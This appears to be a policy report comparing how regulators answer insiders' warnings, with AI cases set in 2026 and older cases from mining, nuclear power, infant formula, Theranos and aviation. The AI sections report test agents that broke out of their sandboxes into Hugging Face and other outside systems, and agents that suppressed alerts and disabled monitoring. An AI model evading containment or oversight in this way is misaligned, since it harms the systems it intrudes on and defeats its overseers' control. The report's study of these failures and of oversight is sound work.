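California's investigation was public by 6 September, 47 days after the disclosure. The actual delay was probably shorter, since Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, 71 days after the disclosure (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quoted him as "looking very closely" at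 both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Working through OpenAI's safety and security committee, which the company was already briefing about the incident, might have been a faster way for Bonta to act. But the committee's power to halt a release could not help, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure and 174 days after the first unauthorised internet access. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the two older bodies of law discussed earlier, unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also alleges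 that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- stop the practices that the state considers unlawful;
- end the alleged public nuisance;
- pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls;
- return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations.

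If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted one violation for every misled customer. Either way, the first two requests matter more for safety than the penalties, because they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

According to Bonta, OpenAI recently told the state that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some people inside the company must therefore have known of many incidents that the public did not. The complaint mentions intrusions into databases of widely used code and into foreign government databases that hold health information. The state apparently learned the number by questioning OpenAI, and Bonta says the company still refuses to describe all the incidents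 in detail.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office. The two sides disagree most sharply about what OpenAI shared. Bonta describes its answers to the state's subpoenas as little more than public material and redacted messages.

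The suit came too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but it could still prevent later ones. Bonta notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If incidents continue, a court order in 2027 would still be useful. No order appears to have been issued by early December. In California's suit against Uber and Lyft, the judge granted a preliminary injunction after 97 days. At that pace, an order in this case would come on 21 February 2027, 225 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

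### Federal and European inquiries

The FTC had taken no public action on Jones's letter, but it became more active in 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* recounts that press reports of an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers appeared on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had begun the inquiry in the summer and was seeking documents on incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The inquiry concerns consumer protection, and the FTC does not appear to have asked a court to restrict any model.

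The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its formal requests for information about the hacking became public only on 14 October.

The Commerce Department had acted far more quickly, issuing its export order on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is the one clear case in which a US authority forced a developer to withdraw a model before anyone had reported serious harm from it. But it is a poor example of how to handle employees' warnings, because the company disputed the evidence and outsiders can hardly tell whether the order prevented any harm.

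### Why OpenAI paused its own work

OpenAI stopped part of its model development twice in 2026. No authority appears to have ordered it to do so either time.

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then let projects resume one by one. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

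OpenAI gave two reasons, the break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

SB 53's penalty for ignoring a framework may have contributed even without any official taking action. But OpenAI wrote the rule and judged for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold. The penalty is also small compared with the "great cost and delays" to its research that OpenAI described. The 15 attorneys general cannot have caused the first halt, because OpenAI had begun to stop the hacking tests on 19 July, two weeks before they wrote. Their letter may have made it harder to resume.

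OpenAI's second pause began on 25 September, when the company suspended the training, evaluation and tool use of its latest models. Customers could still use ChatGPT. Five days earlier, an agent in a test had got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

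In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed, hours before announcing the pause, that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The department found no evidence of any effect, and OpenAI did not confirm the attempt. The warnings had again come from outsiders and the company itself. Asked about AI dangers that week, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

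OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. According to the state's complaint, the six-day pause ended on 1 October, one day after California served its subpoena. The subpoena could compel OpenAI to hand over records but not to extend the pause.

Pressure from officials may still have influenced the September decision. California's investigation was under way, lawmakers were calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for one. OpenAI mentioned only its own safety reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

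OpenAI can act faster than any authority when it wants to. Its new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An outside authority is most useful when a company misses a danger or prefers to keep going.

### Intrusions that nobody had noticed

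Anthropic discovered its own models' intrusions only by searching old records. In July and August, 北京商报 reports, it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside a test. The tests, run with an outside partner, had not been properly isolated. In one case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them.

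Nobody knew about the intrusions while they were happening, so the victims could not complain, Anthropic's employees had nothing to report, and no whistleblower law could have helped. Three incidents occurred in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. A person who read one record every five minutes, eight hours a day, would need almost six working years to review every run. Staff can find such cases only with automated monitoring or by luck.

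Better monitoring would give employees more to disclose. OpenAI's alert on 20 September reached human reviewers within 18 minutes, whereas its agents had operated inside Hugging Face for days without the company's knowledge. An employee who receives an alert can object if managers ignore it. Employees lose that chance if a company switches off monitoring or leaves some tests unmonitored, so a gap in monitoring may itself be one of the most useful things an insider can report.

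Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and suspending non-essential training. The FTC and the European Commission later sent it questions, but neither appears to have ordered these changes.

### Warnings that may have worked in secret

Only the 2024 complaint to the SEC clearly began with a protected disclosure, and it concerned secrecy rules rather than a dangerous model. Jones warned the FTC about unsafe images, but no whistleblower law clearly covered such a report. The Midas Project worked from public documents, and Hugging Face reported the break-in to its own systems. None of the cases from 2026 is publicly known to have started with a covered employee's report under SB 53.

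Employees may still have made such reports, and the reports may have worked. The state does not publish them, and the Attorney General's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. An official could call a company about a skipped test and get the release postponed the same day. The company would have no reason to announce this, and the employee who reported the skipped test would have good reason to stay anonymous. If the test then found a danger and someone fixed it, there would be no incident for journalists to investigate.

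Public cases also overrepresent reports that failed. Jones went to the press and the FTC after trying Microsoft's internal channels; an engineer whose manager had fixed the problem would have had no need to. Suppose employees make 20 confidential reports in a year and half lead to a fix. If one in ten of the successes and half of the failures become public, outsiders will hear of one success and five failures. They will conclude that reporting works about 17 percent of the time, when the true rate is 50 percent.

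The sample could also mislead in the other direction. Confidentiality hides reports that officials never opened, if no visible harm followed. Nobody outside the state government can currently tell whether officials spent a year successfully preventing harm or left the reports unread.

In the Hugging Face case, Bonta wrote in November that OpenAI's secrecy had left the true extent of its violations unknown, which suggests that any employees who had contacted the state had not given it a full account. They may still have supplied leads that the complaint deliberately conceals. The yearly summaries could reveal more, but only if they include what the office did with each report and how soon. The number of reports alone would show how willing employees are to speak, but not whether anyone acted on what they said.

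### Response times

For the Hugging Face break-in, the table counts days from OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July 2026.

| Case | Who raised the alarm, and to whom | What the authority did | Days | Had harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's image generator | An employee, to the FTC, 6 March 2024 | Nothing public | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements | Whistleblowers, to the SEC, 1 July 2024 | Nothing public | None | Yes, if the allegation was right |
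| Grok's sexualised images | Victims, users and journalists, in public, early January 2026 | California opened an investigation, then demanded a halt | About 14 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project, in public, February 2026 | Nothing public | None | None reported |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Not disclosed by Commerce | Commerce restricted access to two models | 3 from release | None reported |
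| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, to the FBI and the public; then OpenAI, to the public | European Commission in talks with OpenAI | 10 | Yes |
| | | Fifteen states asked OpenAI to stop such tests | 13 | Yes |
| | | Alabama announced a subpoena | 34 | Yes |
| | | California's investigation was public | 47 | Yes |
| | | California served a subpoena | 71 | Yes |
| | | FTC inquiry was public | 71 | Yes |
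| | | California sued | 118 | Yes |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, to the victims and the public, July and August 2026 | FTC and European Commission asked for information | Unclear | Yes |

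## Cases from industries whose regulators can stop work

AI authorities have mostly acted after harm, and one explanation is that few of them can order a company to stop anything. Older industries provide a test of that explanation, because US regulators of mines, nuclear plants, infant formula, medical laboratories and aircraft can all halt work or take a product out of use, usually without going to a judge first. If the lack of this power were the whole explanation, insiders' warnings in these industries would regularly lead to action in time. Some do, but in the best-known cases officials had ample power and used it late or left the company to act.

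### Mining: a right to an inspection

American miners have a right that no AI employee has: they can make the government come and look. Under section 103(g) of the Mine Act of 1977, which a handbook of the federal mine regulator, MSHA, quotes, miners with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger have "a right to obtain an immediate inspection". The process has four steps:

1. The miner notifies MSHA, which runs a complaint line around the clock and accepts anonymous complaints.
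2. If the complaint suggests an imminent danger, MSHA must notify the mine's operator "forthwith", and it tells the operator to investigate at once.
3. An inspector goes to the mine. Inspectors do not need a warrant.
4. If the inspector finds an imminent danger, section 107(a) requires an order that clears the affected area of everyone except the people needed to remove the danger. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

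No judge has to approve the order. The operator can contest it before an independent commission, but the miners leave first.

The Act defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can fix the problem. This definition writes the timing condition into law, because the inspector has to compare the time until the harm with the time a repair would take. The threshold for harm is also far lower than SB 53's, since a serious injury to one miner is enough.

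The best figures on how MSHA responds to hazard complaints come from Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Can Improve How It Responds to and Tracks Hazardous Condition Complaints* (2016), an audit by the department's inspector general. MSHA logged 7,933 complaints from January 2012 to February 2015, or about 210 a month. Only 165 of them, about 2 percent, alleged an imminent danger. In those cases, most districts took an average of 40 minutes to notify the operator, though the auditors excluded four much slower cases, the longest of which took 45 hours. MSHA began 81 percent of all its complaint investigations within five days and 92 percent within ten. Safety+Health's *MSHA needs to improve consistency in recording and addressing complaints* reported that MSHA's head later said the agency had begun every section 103(g) investigation of an imminent danger within one day so far in fiscal 2016.

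These are by far the fastest response times of any complaint system discussed here. The right to an inspection is probably a large part of the reason, because it requires officials to send an inspector instead of setting the complaint aside.

The right took time from regular inspections, because inspectors had to look into complaints that described no real hazard, such as one about a dirty bathhouse. One caller told MSHA only to "bring about five or six inspectors and you will see for yourself". The staff who took the calls generally had no mining experience, and when the auditors made 12 deliberately vague test calls, ten of the people who answered asked no follow-up questions. An AI hotline with untrained staff would do worse, because "the model passed an evaluation it never took" is harder to understand than "the trucks are unsafe".

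Stop orders, even frequent ones, can deal with particular dangers but may do little about a company that keeps creating new ones. In 2009, inspectors ordered miners out of parts of the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia 48 times. The operator fixed each problem well enough to resume work and then let others develop, and its guards radioed warnings underground when inspectors arrived. On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners.

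### Nuclear power: how the regulator sorts warnings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and keeps inspectors at the plants. It calls a warning an "allegation" until it has established whether the warning is true. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) requires any employee who receives one to forward it to a coordinator within five calendar days. The coordinator then convenes a review board, normally within 30 days of receipt. The board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other responsible official. It judges how much the matter affects safety and decides whether to inspect the plant, question the company or pass the matter to investigators.

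Until the board has met, staff generally do not check whether the allegation is true or discuss it with the company. But they must respond immediately to an "overriding safety issue".

The NRC aims to finish its work on simple safety concerns within six months, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. It already had such targets in March 2002, when it aimed to close 70 percent of technical allegations within 150 days, 90 percent within 180 and all of them within 360, excluding those that needed immediate action or involved deliberate wrongdoing.

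These periods suit a machine that runs for decades but are too long for the safety tester who has 21 days until a model's release. The first board meeting could come nine days after the release, and a six-month evaluation would last longer than two of the recent intervals between Mythos models. Any action before the release would depend on the tester persuading whoever took the call that the missing test was an overriding safety issue.

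When the NRC treats a matter as urgent, it usually telephones the company and asks it to investigate and correct the problem. This is quick, and the company already has the staff, equipment and records. But it also means trusting the company that an employee has just complained about. In less urgent cases, the NRC avoids sending an allegation to the company when doing so would expose the source or when the allegation concerns the managers who would respond. In 2009, POGO argued that the agency should send "as few allegations as possible" back to companies. The agency's policy at the time was to send as many as possible.

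The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down. It can make the order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it or if the violation was wilful, and the company must then comply while it waits for a hearing. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. That March, the agency received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the shutdown about a week later, on 31 March.

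The Peach Bottom tip was close to an ideal preventive disclosure. It described conduct that was clearly forbidden and that inspectors could check by visiting at night, and the order came before any accident. An allegation that a company has misunderstood its own reactor design takes much longer to settle.

The power to order shutdowns may be useful even though such orders are rare. GAO notes that companies sometimes close plants themselves, usually after substantial NRC involvement, and that the NRC can then keep a plant closed until it is satisfied. But GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) found that the NRC had no guidelines for deciding when to shut a plant down, and had closed some plants but not others with similar problems.

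### Millstone: years of warnings

The Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut shows how little these powers can achieve if nobody uses them. An NRC review, summarised in NRC (1996), found that Millstone had generated a high volume of safety concerns and harassment complaints since the late 1980s. The agency had inspected, confirmed many of the concerns and penalised the owner, Northeast Utilities, but the same problems continued. In August 1991, an internal task group had told the company's managers about many of the underlying causes.

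The best-known warning came from George Galatis, an engineer at the company. To refuel a reactor, operators move used fuel into a pool of cooling water. At Millstone's Unit 1 they routinely moved the entire core, although the plant's safety analysis treated a smaller transfer as the normal case. Too much hot fuel could overload the pool's cooling system. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, Galatis sent a memo to a vice president in May 1993 and threatened to go to the NRC, and the company set up a task force on "George's issues".

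Galatis and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC on 21 August 1995. They alleged that Unit 1 had operated in violation of its licence for about 20 years, and asked the agency to reject the company's request to make full transfers a normal practice. Taylor (1996) told the commissioners in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* that the staff approved the request on 9 November, 80 days after the petition and one day after a public meeting about it. The staff had made their own assessment and judged the practice acceptable with the changes the company proposed. They left the alleged past violations to separate investigations.

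The NRC's inspector general then found that regional staff had known about the full transfers but said they had not realised that the practice conflicted with the plant's safety analysis. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate it. In a letter to a senator on 30 November, the agency's chairman, Shirley Jackson, wrote that the NRC should have paid attention sooner (NRC (1995)). The agency had a right of entry, a written standard and inspectors working at the site, but the inspectors had not compared the practice they saw with the standard.

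Millstone's reactors had all stopped by the end of March 1996, Unit 1 for refuelling and the others over safety problems. The NRC then kept them closed. It ordered independent oversight of the company's design corrections on 14 August 1996, 359 days after Galatis's petition. On 24 October it ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns without retaliation and to hire outsiders to oversee the plan. GAO concluded that at Millstone and two other plants, the NRC forced the owners to fix their problems only after the owners had shut the plants voluntarily. The NRC had let the problems persist because it trusted the plants' backup systems and the owners' promises.

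In December 1997 the agency proposed a $2.1 million penalty (NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997)). GAO reported that each day of a shutdown cost a plant's owner between $249,000 and $310,000, so the penalty equalled the cost of closing one reactor for about a week. Unit 3 stayed closed for more than two years and Unit 1 never reopened, so the closures cost the owner far more than the penalty. This suggests that SB 53's $1 million penalties would worry a large AI developer much less than a power to postpone its releases.

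The NRC later found that the company had shown "careless disregard" of its requirements when it moved the fuel (NRC), which largely vindicated Galatis. The agency also found that the violations it penalised had caused no actual harm to the public. In that sense the warnings at Millstone were preventive, since the company had to repair the plant before any accident occurred. But the plant had redundant safety systems, which allowed the response to take years without an accident. An AI company that guards its model weights badly may have no such backup once a thief gets in.

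The slowness is partly understandable. The reviewers found that the vast majority of Millstone employees' concerns had little safety significance, while a few proved important. Officials who have read a hundred minor complaints about a plant are likely to assume the next one is minor too. The reviewers saw signs that some NRC staff had come to regard allegations as "a necessary burden". NRC continues to receive allegations, including 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*.

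### Infant formula: 102 days to an inspection

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter food factories, take samples and order recalls. In 2021 it received two whistleblower complaints about the Abbott factory in Sturgis, Michigan, a major source of the country's powdered infant formula.

A February 2021 complaint about an Abbott infant formula plant went to the Labor Department, which forwarded it to the FDA. CBS News' *FDA "inadvertently archived" complaint about Abbott infant formula plant, audit says* reported that an FDA employee archived the email by mistake, and that it came to light only when a reporter asked for it in June 2022. By then the plant had closed, causing a national shortage, and had begun to reopen.

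The second complaint, a detailed disclosure, was dated 19 October 2021, according to *OIG to Determine Whether FDA Followed the Inspections and Recall Process*, a collection of the documents by the food-safety lawyer Bill Marler. In it, a former factory worker alleged serious failures of hygiene and record-keeping. The disclosure came at a good time, because in September FDA inspectors had found that Abbott was not keeping a building at the factory clean, and the agency had learned of a possible link between Abbott's formula and an infant's infection with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns.

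*The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the FDA began an inspection 102 days after receiving the October complaint. Staff did not pass the complaint up to senior leaders, who learned of it after nearly four months. The FDA had no deadlines for starting urgent inspections. A COVID-19 outbreak at the factory also delayed the visit in January.

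| Date | Event | Days since the FDA received the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2021 | The FDA receives the complaint | 0 |
| 31 January 2022 | Inspection begins | 102 |
| 1 February 2022 | The FDA has taken samples that prove to contain *Cronobacter* | 103 |
| 17 February 2022 | The FDA warns parents, and Abbott recalls several products | 119 |

The FDA took 17 days to get a product off the shelves once inspectors were inside the factory, but it had taken six times as long to send them after receiving the complaint. During that delay, the agency received two more reports about infants who had consumed formula from the factory, one of an illness and one of a death.

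Nobody has established that a faster inspection would have saved these infants. Nestle (2024) counts one infant with *Salmonella* and four with *Cronobacter*, two of whom died. But the FDA did not find *Cronobacter* in the product samples it tested in connection with the two later reports, and genetic tests did not match bacteria from the factory with those from the only two patients investigators had samples from. Abbott denies that its formula caused the illnesses. The factory could still have been the source, since inspectors could not sample everything and had no bacteria from the other patients. The delay was a clear failure to investigate a serious risk, even if contamination at the factory did not cause these deaths.

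Abbott decided to recall the formula while the inspection was under way. The inspector general found that the FDA lacked adequate procedures for ordering an infant formula recall. Officials who have never prepared to use a power are slow to use it in an emergency, even if the law is clear.

The shutdown also left parents across the country struggling for months to find formula, including special formulas for infants with medical conditions. An official considering whether to withdraw a widely used AI model would face a similar problem, because hospitals and software companies might depend on it. The more users a product has, the stronger the evidence officials will want before they stop it.

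### Blood testing: a fast inspection and a slow sanction

Erika Cheung worked in the laboratory of Theranos, a company that claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. She saw that the company's devices often failed quality checks and resigned in April 2014. On 19 September 2015, she sent a complaint to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived three days later.

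The longest delay by far was the 17 months between Cheung's departure and her complaint. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in the summer of 2015 the company's lawyers threatened to sue her. Better protection for former employees might have saved more time than any improvement at CMS. The pending federal AI bill would provide such protection.

In her report, Cheung also told the inspectors where to look, which made their right of entry much more useful. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou recounts that an inspector who visited Theranos in 2013 saw a laboratory with conventional machines, but not the room that held the company's own devices.

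The inspectors found so many problems that they came back, and they finished on 20 November. On 25 January 2016, CMS told Theranos that some of its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Among other problems, the laboratory had reported results of a blood-clotting test even though quality checks had failed. Doctors use that test to set doses of blood thinners, so a wrong result can lead to a stroke or severe bleeding. On 7 July, CMS announced sanctions, including the loss of the laboratory's certificate and a two-year ban on Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from owning or running a laboratory. Theranos said in October that it would close its laboratories.

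The regulator issued its finding 128 days after Cheung's complaint and imposed sanctions 292 days after it. Theranos had been testing patients since 2013, and in 2016 it voided two years of results from its devices, so the complaint came too late for many patients. Harm from bad blood tests accumulates with each patient, so the complaint still protected people who would have been tested in 2017. A newspaper investigation published in October 2015 added to the pressure, so the complaint was not solely responsible for the outcome.

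### Aviation: the same power, used at different speeds

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production. He warned that exhausted employees were working out of sequence to meet the schedule, and that this could lead to dangerous mistakes. Boeing continued production. A new 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

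Pierson raised his concerns inside Boeing 142 days before the first crash but took them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only after the second. His warning was about the factory, while investigators blamed both crashes mainly on software that pushed the aircraft's nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Pierson argues that production faults may explain why the sensors failed. Ethiopian investigators did point to electrical faults in the aircraft that crashed there, but American investigators disagreed. If the FAA had received the warning in June and closed the factory, airlines would still have been flying the 737 MAXs they already had, with the same software.

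After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA had told pilots how to respond if the software activated wrongly, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on correcting it. Spread evenly over 30 to 45 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two or three years, or roughly a 10 percent chance of a crash in any three months. The risk was probably lower at first because the fleet was still small, but the second crash came about three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so.

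On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type the next day and let them fly again later that month, once airlines had inspected them. Investigators found that four bolts were missing from the panel when the aircraft left the factory, the kind of mistake Pierson had feared.

The FAA had the same authority to ground aircraft in 2018, 2019 and 2024. In December 2018, officials had a probability calculated in a spreadsheet. In 2024, they had an aircraft with a hole in it, an obvious group of similar aircraft to check, and the memory of having waited too long before. An AI insider's warning will usually be more like the 2018 estimate than the visible damage of 2024.

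### Five conditions compared

Five features of these industries seem to matter for whether a warning can lead regulators to prevent harm: the power to stop work, technical staff, a right of entry, a clear standard to measure the company against, and a process slow enough to interrupt. The table compares the industries and three of the AI authorities described earlier on these features.

| Regulator | Stop power | Technical staff | Right of entry | Clear standard | Slow enough to interrupt |
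|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines (MSHA) | Yes, on the spot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, but a roof can fall without warning |
| Nuclear plants (NRC) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes, the plant's licence and design | Usually |
| Infant formula (FDA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as batches keep selling |
| Medical laboratories (CMS) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, as each test can do harm |
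| Aircraft (FAA) | Yes | Yes, but it relies heavily on manufacturers' staff | Yes | Mostly | Yes, between flights |
| California's Attorney General | Through a court | Probably few | No | Mainly the company's own framework | Depends on the danger |
| EU AI Office | Yes, over supply in the EU | A few dozen | To the model, after consulting member states | A duty to mitigate risks, with no fixed limits | Depends on the danger |
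| US Commerce Department | Yes, on disputed grounds | Yes, in its testing centre | By agreement | None published | Depends on the danger |

All five older regulators have the first three features and most of the fourth, so these features cannot explain why MSHA starts most investigations within days while the FDA took 102 days to begin one. The more telling difference is that MSHA has to inspect when a miner complains, while the FDA had no deadline. CMS also moved quickly, but because an experienced inspector acted on the complaint at once. The complaints about Abbott stayed with people who could not order an inspection.

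How easily an official can check a warning seems to matter just as much. The NRC acted in about a week on the report of sleeping operators, but took a year to issue its first order after Galatis's petition, which depended on design documents. The safety tester's report is one of the easier kinds to check, since anyone with the logs can see whether a test took place. A report that a model is deceiving its developer would be more like Galatis's petition, because there is less agreement about what counts as proof.

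Like the public AI cases, these famous cases probably exaggerate how often warnings fail. They are better evidence that the power to stop work is not enough on its own than that it is ineffective. Officials acted late at Millstone and Theranos, but they would have achieved much less without this power.

### Where the analogies fail

A mine inspector can measure the danger of an explosion with a handheld meter that shows the methane concentration in seconds. Methane explodes when it makes up about 5 to 15 percent of the air. No instrument measures an AI model's willingness to evade control, and tests for dangerous abilities can miss what a model will do in real use. An order to leave a mine also gets miners away from the danger, but no such order could protect the public from a model whose weights are on the internet. The mining example is most useful for dangers that an inspector could check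 in a day, such as a disconnected monitoring system or a missing safety test.

Nuclear regulation depends on reactors staying in one place and changing slowly. A reactor needs a licence before it starts, and the NRC can withhold permission to restart. AI developers need no such licence, and their models change much faster. Staffing also differs greatly. In 1997 the NRC had about 3,000 staff for 110 reactors, or 27 per reactor, although some worked on other things. The EU unit that evaluates models has roughly one person for each company that has received a request for information.

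The comparison with infant formula fails mainly because published model weights are harder to recall. A parent can throw away a suspect tin, and the factory's stock is in warehouses, labeled with batch numbers. Copies of weights have no such labels, and their owners need not return them. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than formula, since the developer can cut off every customer within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

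Theranos was easier to catch than an AI company might be, because other laboratories could test the same patient's blood with an accepted, more reliable method, and inspectors could compare the results. If a developer reports that its model cannot help with biological weapons, inspectors often have no accepted method for checking the claim, and two competent teams may test the same model and disagree. A developer that conceals a bad result is more like Theranos, because inspectors can compare its public claim with its own records.

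Aircraft crashes are visible, airlines know where each aircraft is, and the FAA can ground a whole type with a single order. Some AI failures, such as the intrusions that Anthropic found only in its old records, leave no visible damage to prompt officials to act. Aircraft also have to land regularly, which gives mechanics a chance to inspect them. An AI agent can run for days without a natural stopping point, so a regulator that wants one will have to require the company to build it in.

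## What statistical studies show about complaints, inspections and harm

Statistical studies also count ordinary complaints that get no press coverage, which collections of famous cases leave out. The studies most useful for prevention measure whether inspections and complaints reduce later harm, and how quickly officials respond. Research on corporate fraud mostly covers detection and punishment, which can come years after the damage.

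### Why complaint data mislead

Comparing workplaces inspected after a complaint with workplaces never inspected doesn't show whether complaints prevent harm, because workers are more likely to complain about dangerous workplaces. Suppose that factories with complaints average eight injuries a year and other factories average three. If inspections cut injuries by a quarter in the first group, those factories still average six a year. That is twice the average elsewhere, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that inspections double injuries.

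Comparing the same factories before and after a complaint can make inspections look more effective than they are. Workers are more likely to complain after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without an inspection.

Random selection deals with both problems. If regulators choose which factories to inspect by lottery, the inspected and uninspected factories should on average differ only in the inspection, so a later difference in injuries is probably its effect.

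### Random inspections

California's workplace safety agency chooses some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (interval, 8 to 51 percent). The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

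The study is not quite a randomized trial. The U.S. Department of Labor explains in a review with the same title that the researchers did not have the list from which the state drew its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible, and the department rated the causal evidence "moderate".

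Most of the older evidence is weaker. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Research Synthesis* (2014) covers 27 studies of workplace safety enforcement and rates only five "moderate" and none "high". Two of those five compared firms inspected in the spring with firms inspected late in the same year. One found 16 percent fewer injuries in the spring group in 1973 but no significant difference in 1974, and the other found no significant difference in 1976 or 1977. This method can detect only effects that appear within about nine months.

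The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, randomly allocated some of its inspections among workplaces with very high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average according to Arnold Ventures, a research funder. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each of these inspections led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. That is very close to the Californian result, so it is fairly safe to say that inspections prevent some injuries.

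Johnson and his co-authors also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. Such forecasts need a long record of past injuries. The figures imply that a typical workplace in the programme would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without a visit. An AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes, so it depends more on insiders to tell it where to look.

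### Whether complaints point to the right places

Complaints seem to direct officials towards real problems. Colmer, Evans and Shimshack (2023, *Environmental citizen complaints*) studied more than 130,000 environmental complaints in Texas and found that they led to sharp increases in monitoring and enforcement. Investigations prompted by complaints also uncovered more violations, and more severe ones, than standard monitoring did. The researchers argue that if the two kinds of investigation cost about the same, the regulator gets considerably more for its money by following up complaints. However, they did not measure how much pollution the follow-up prevented.

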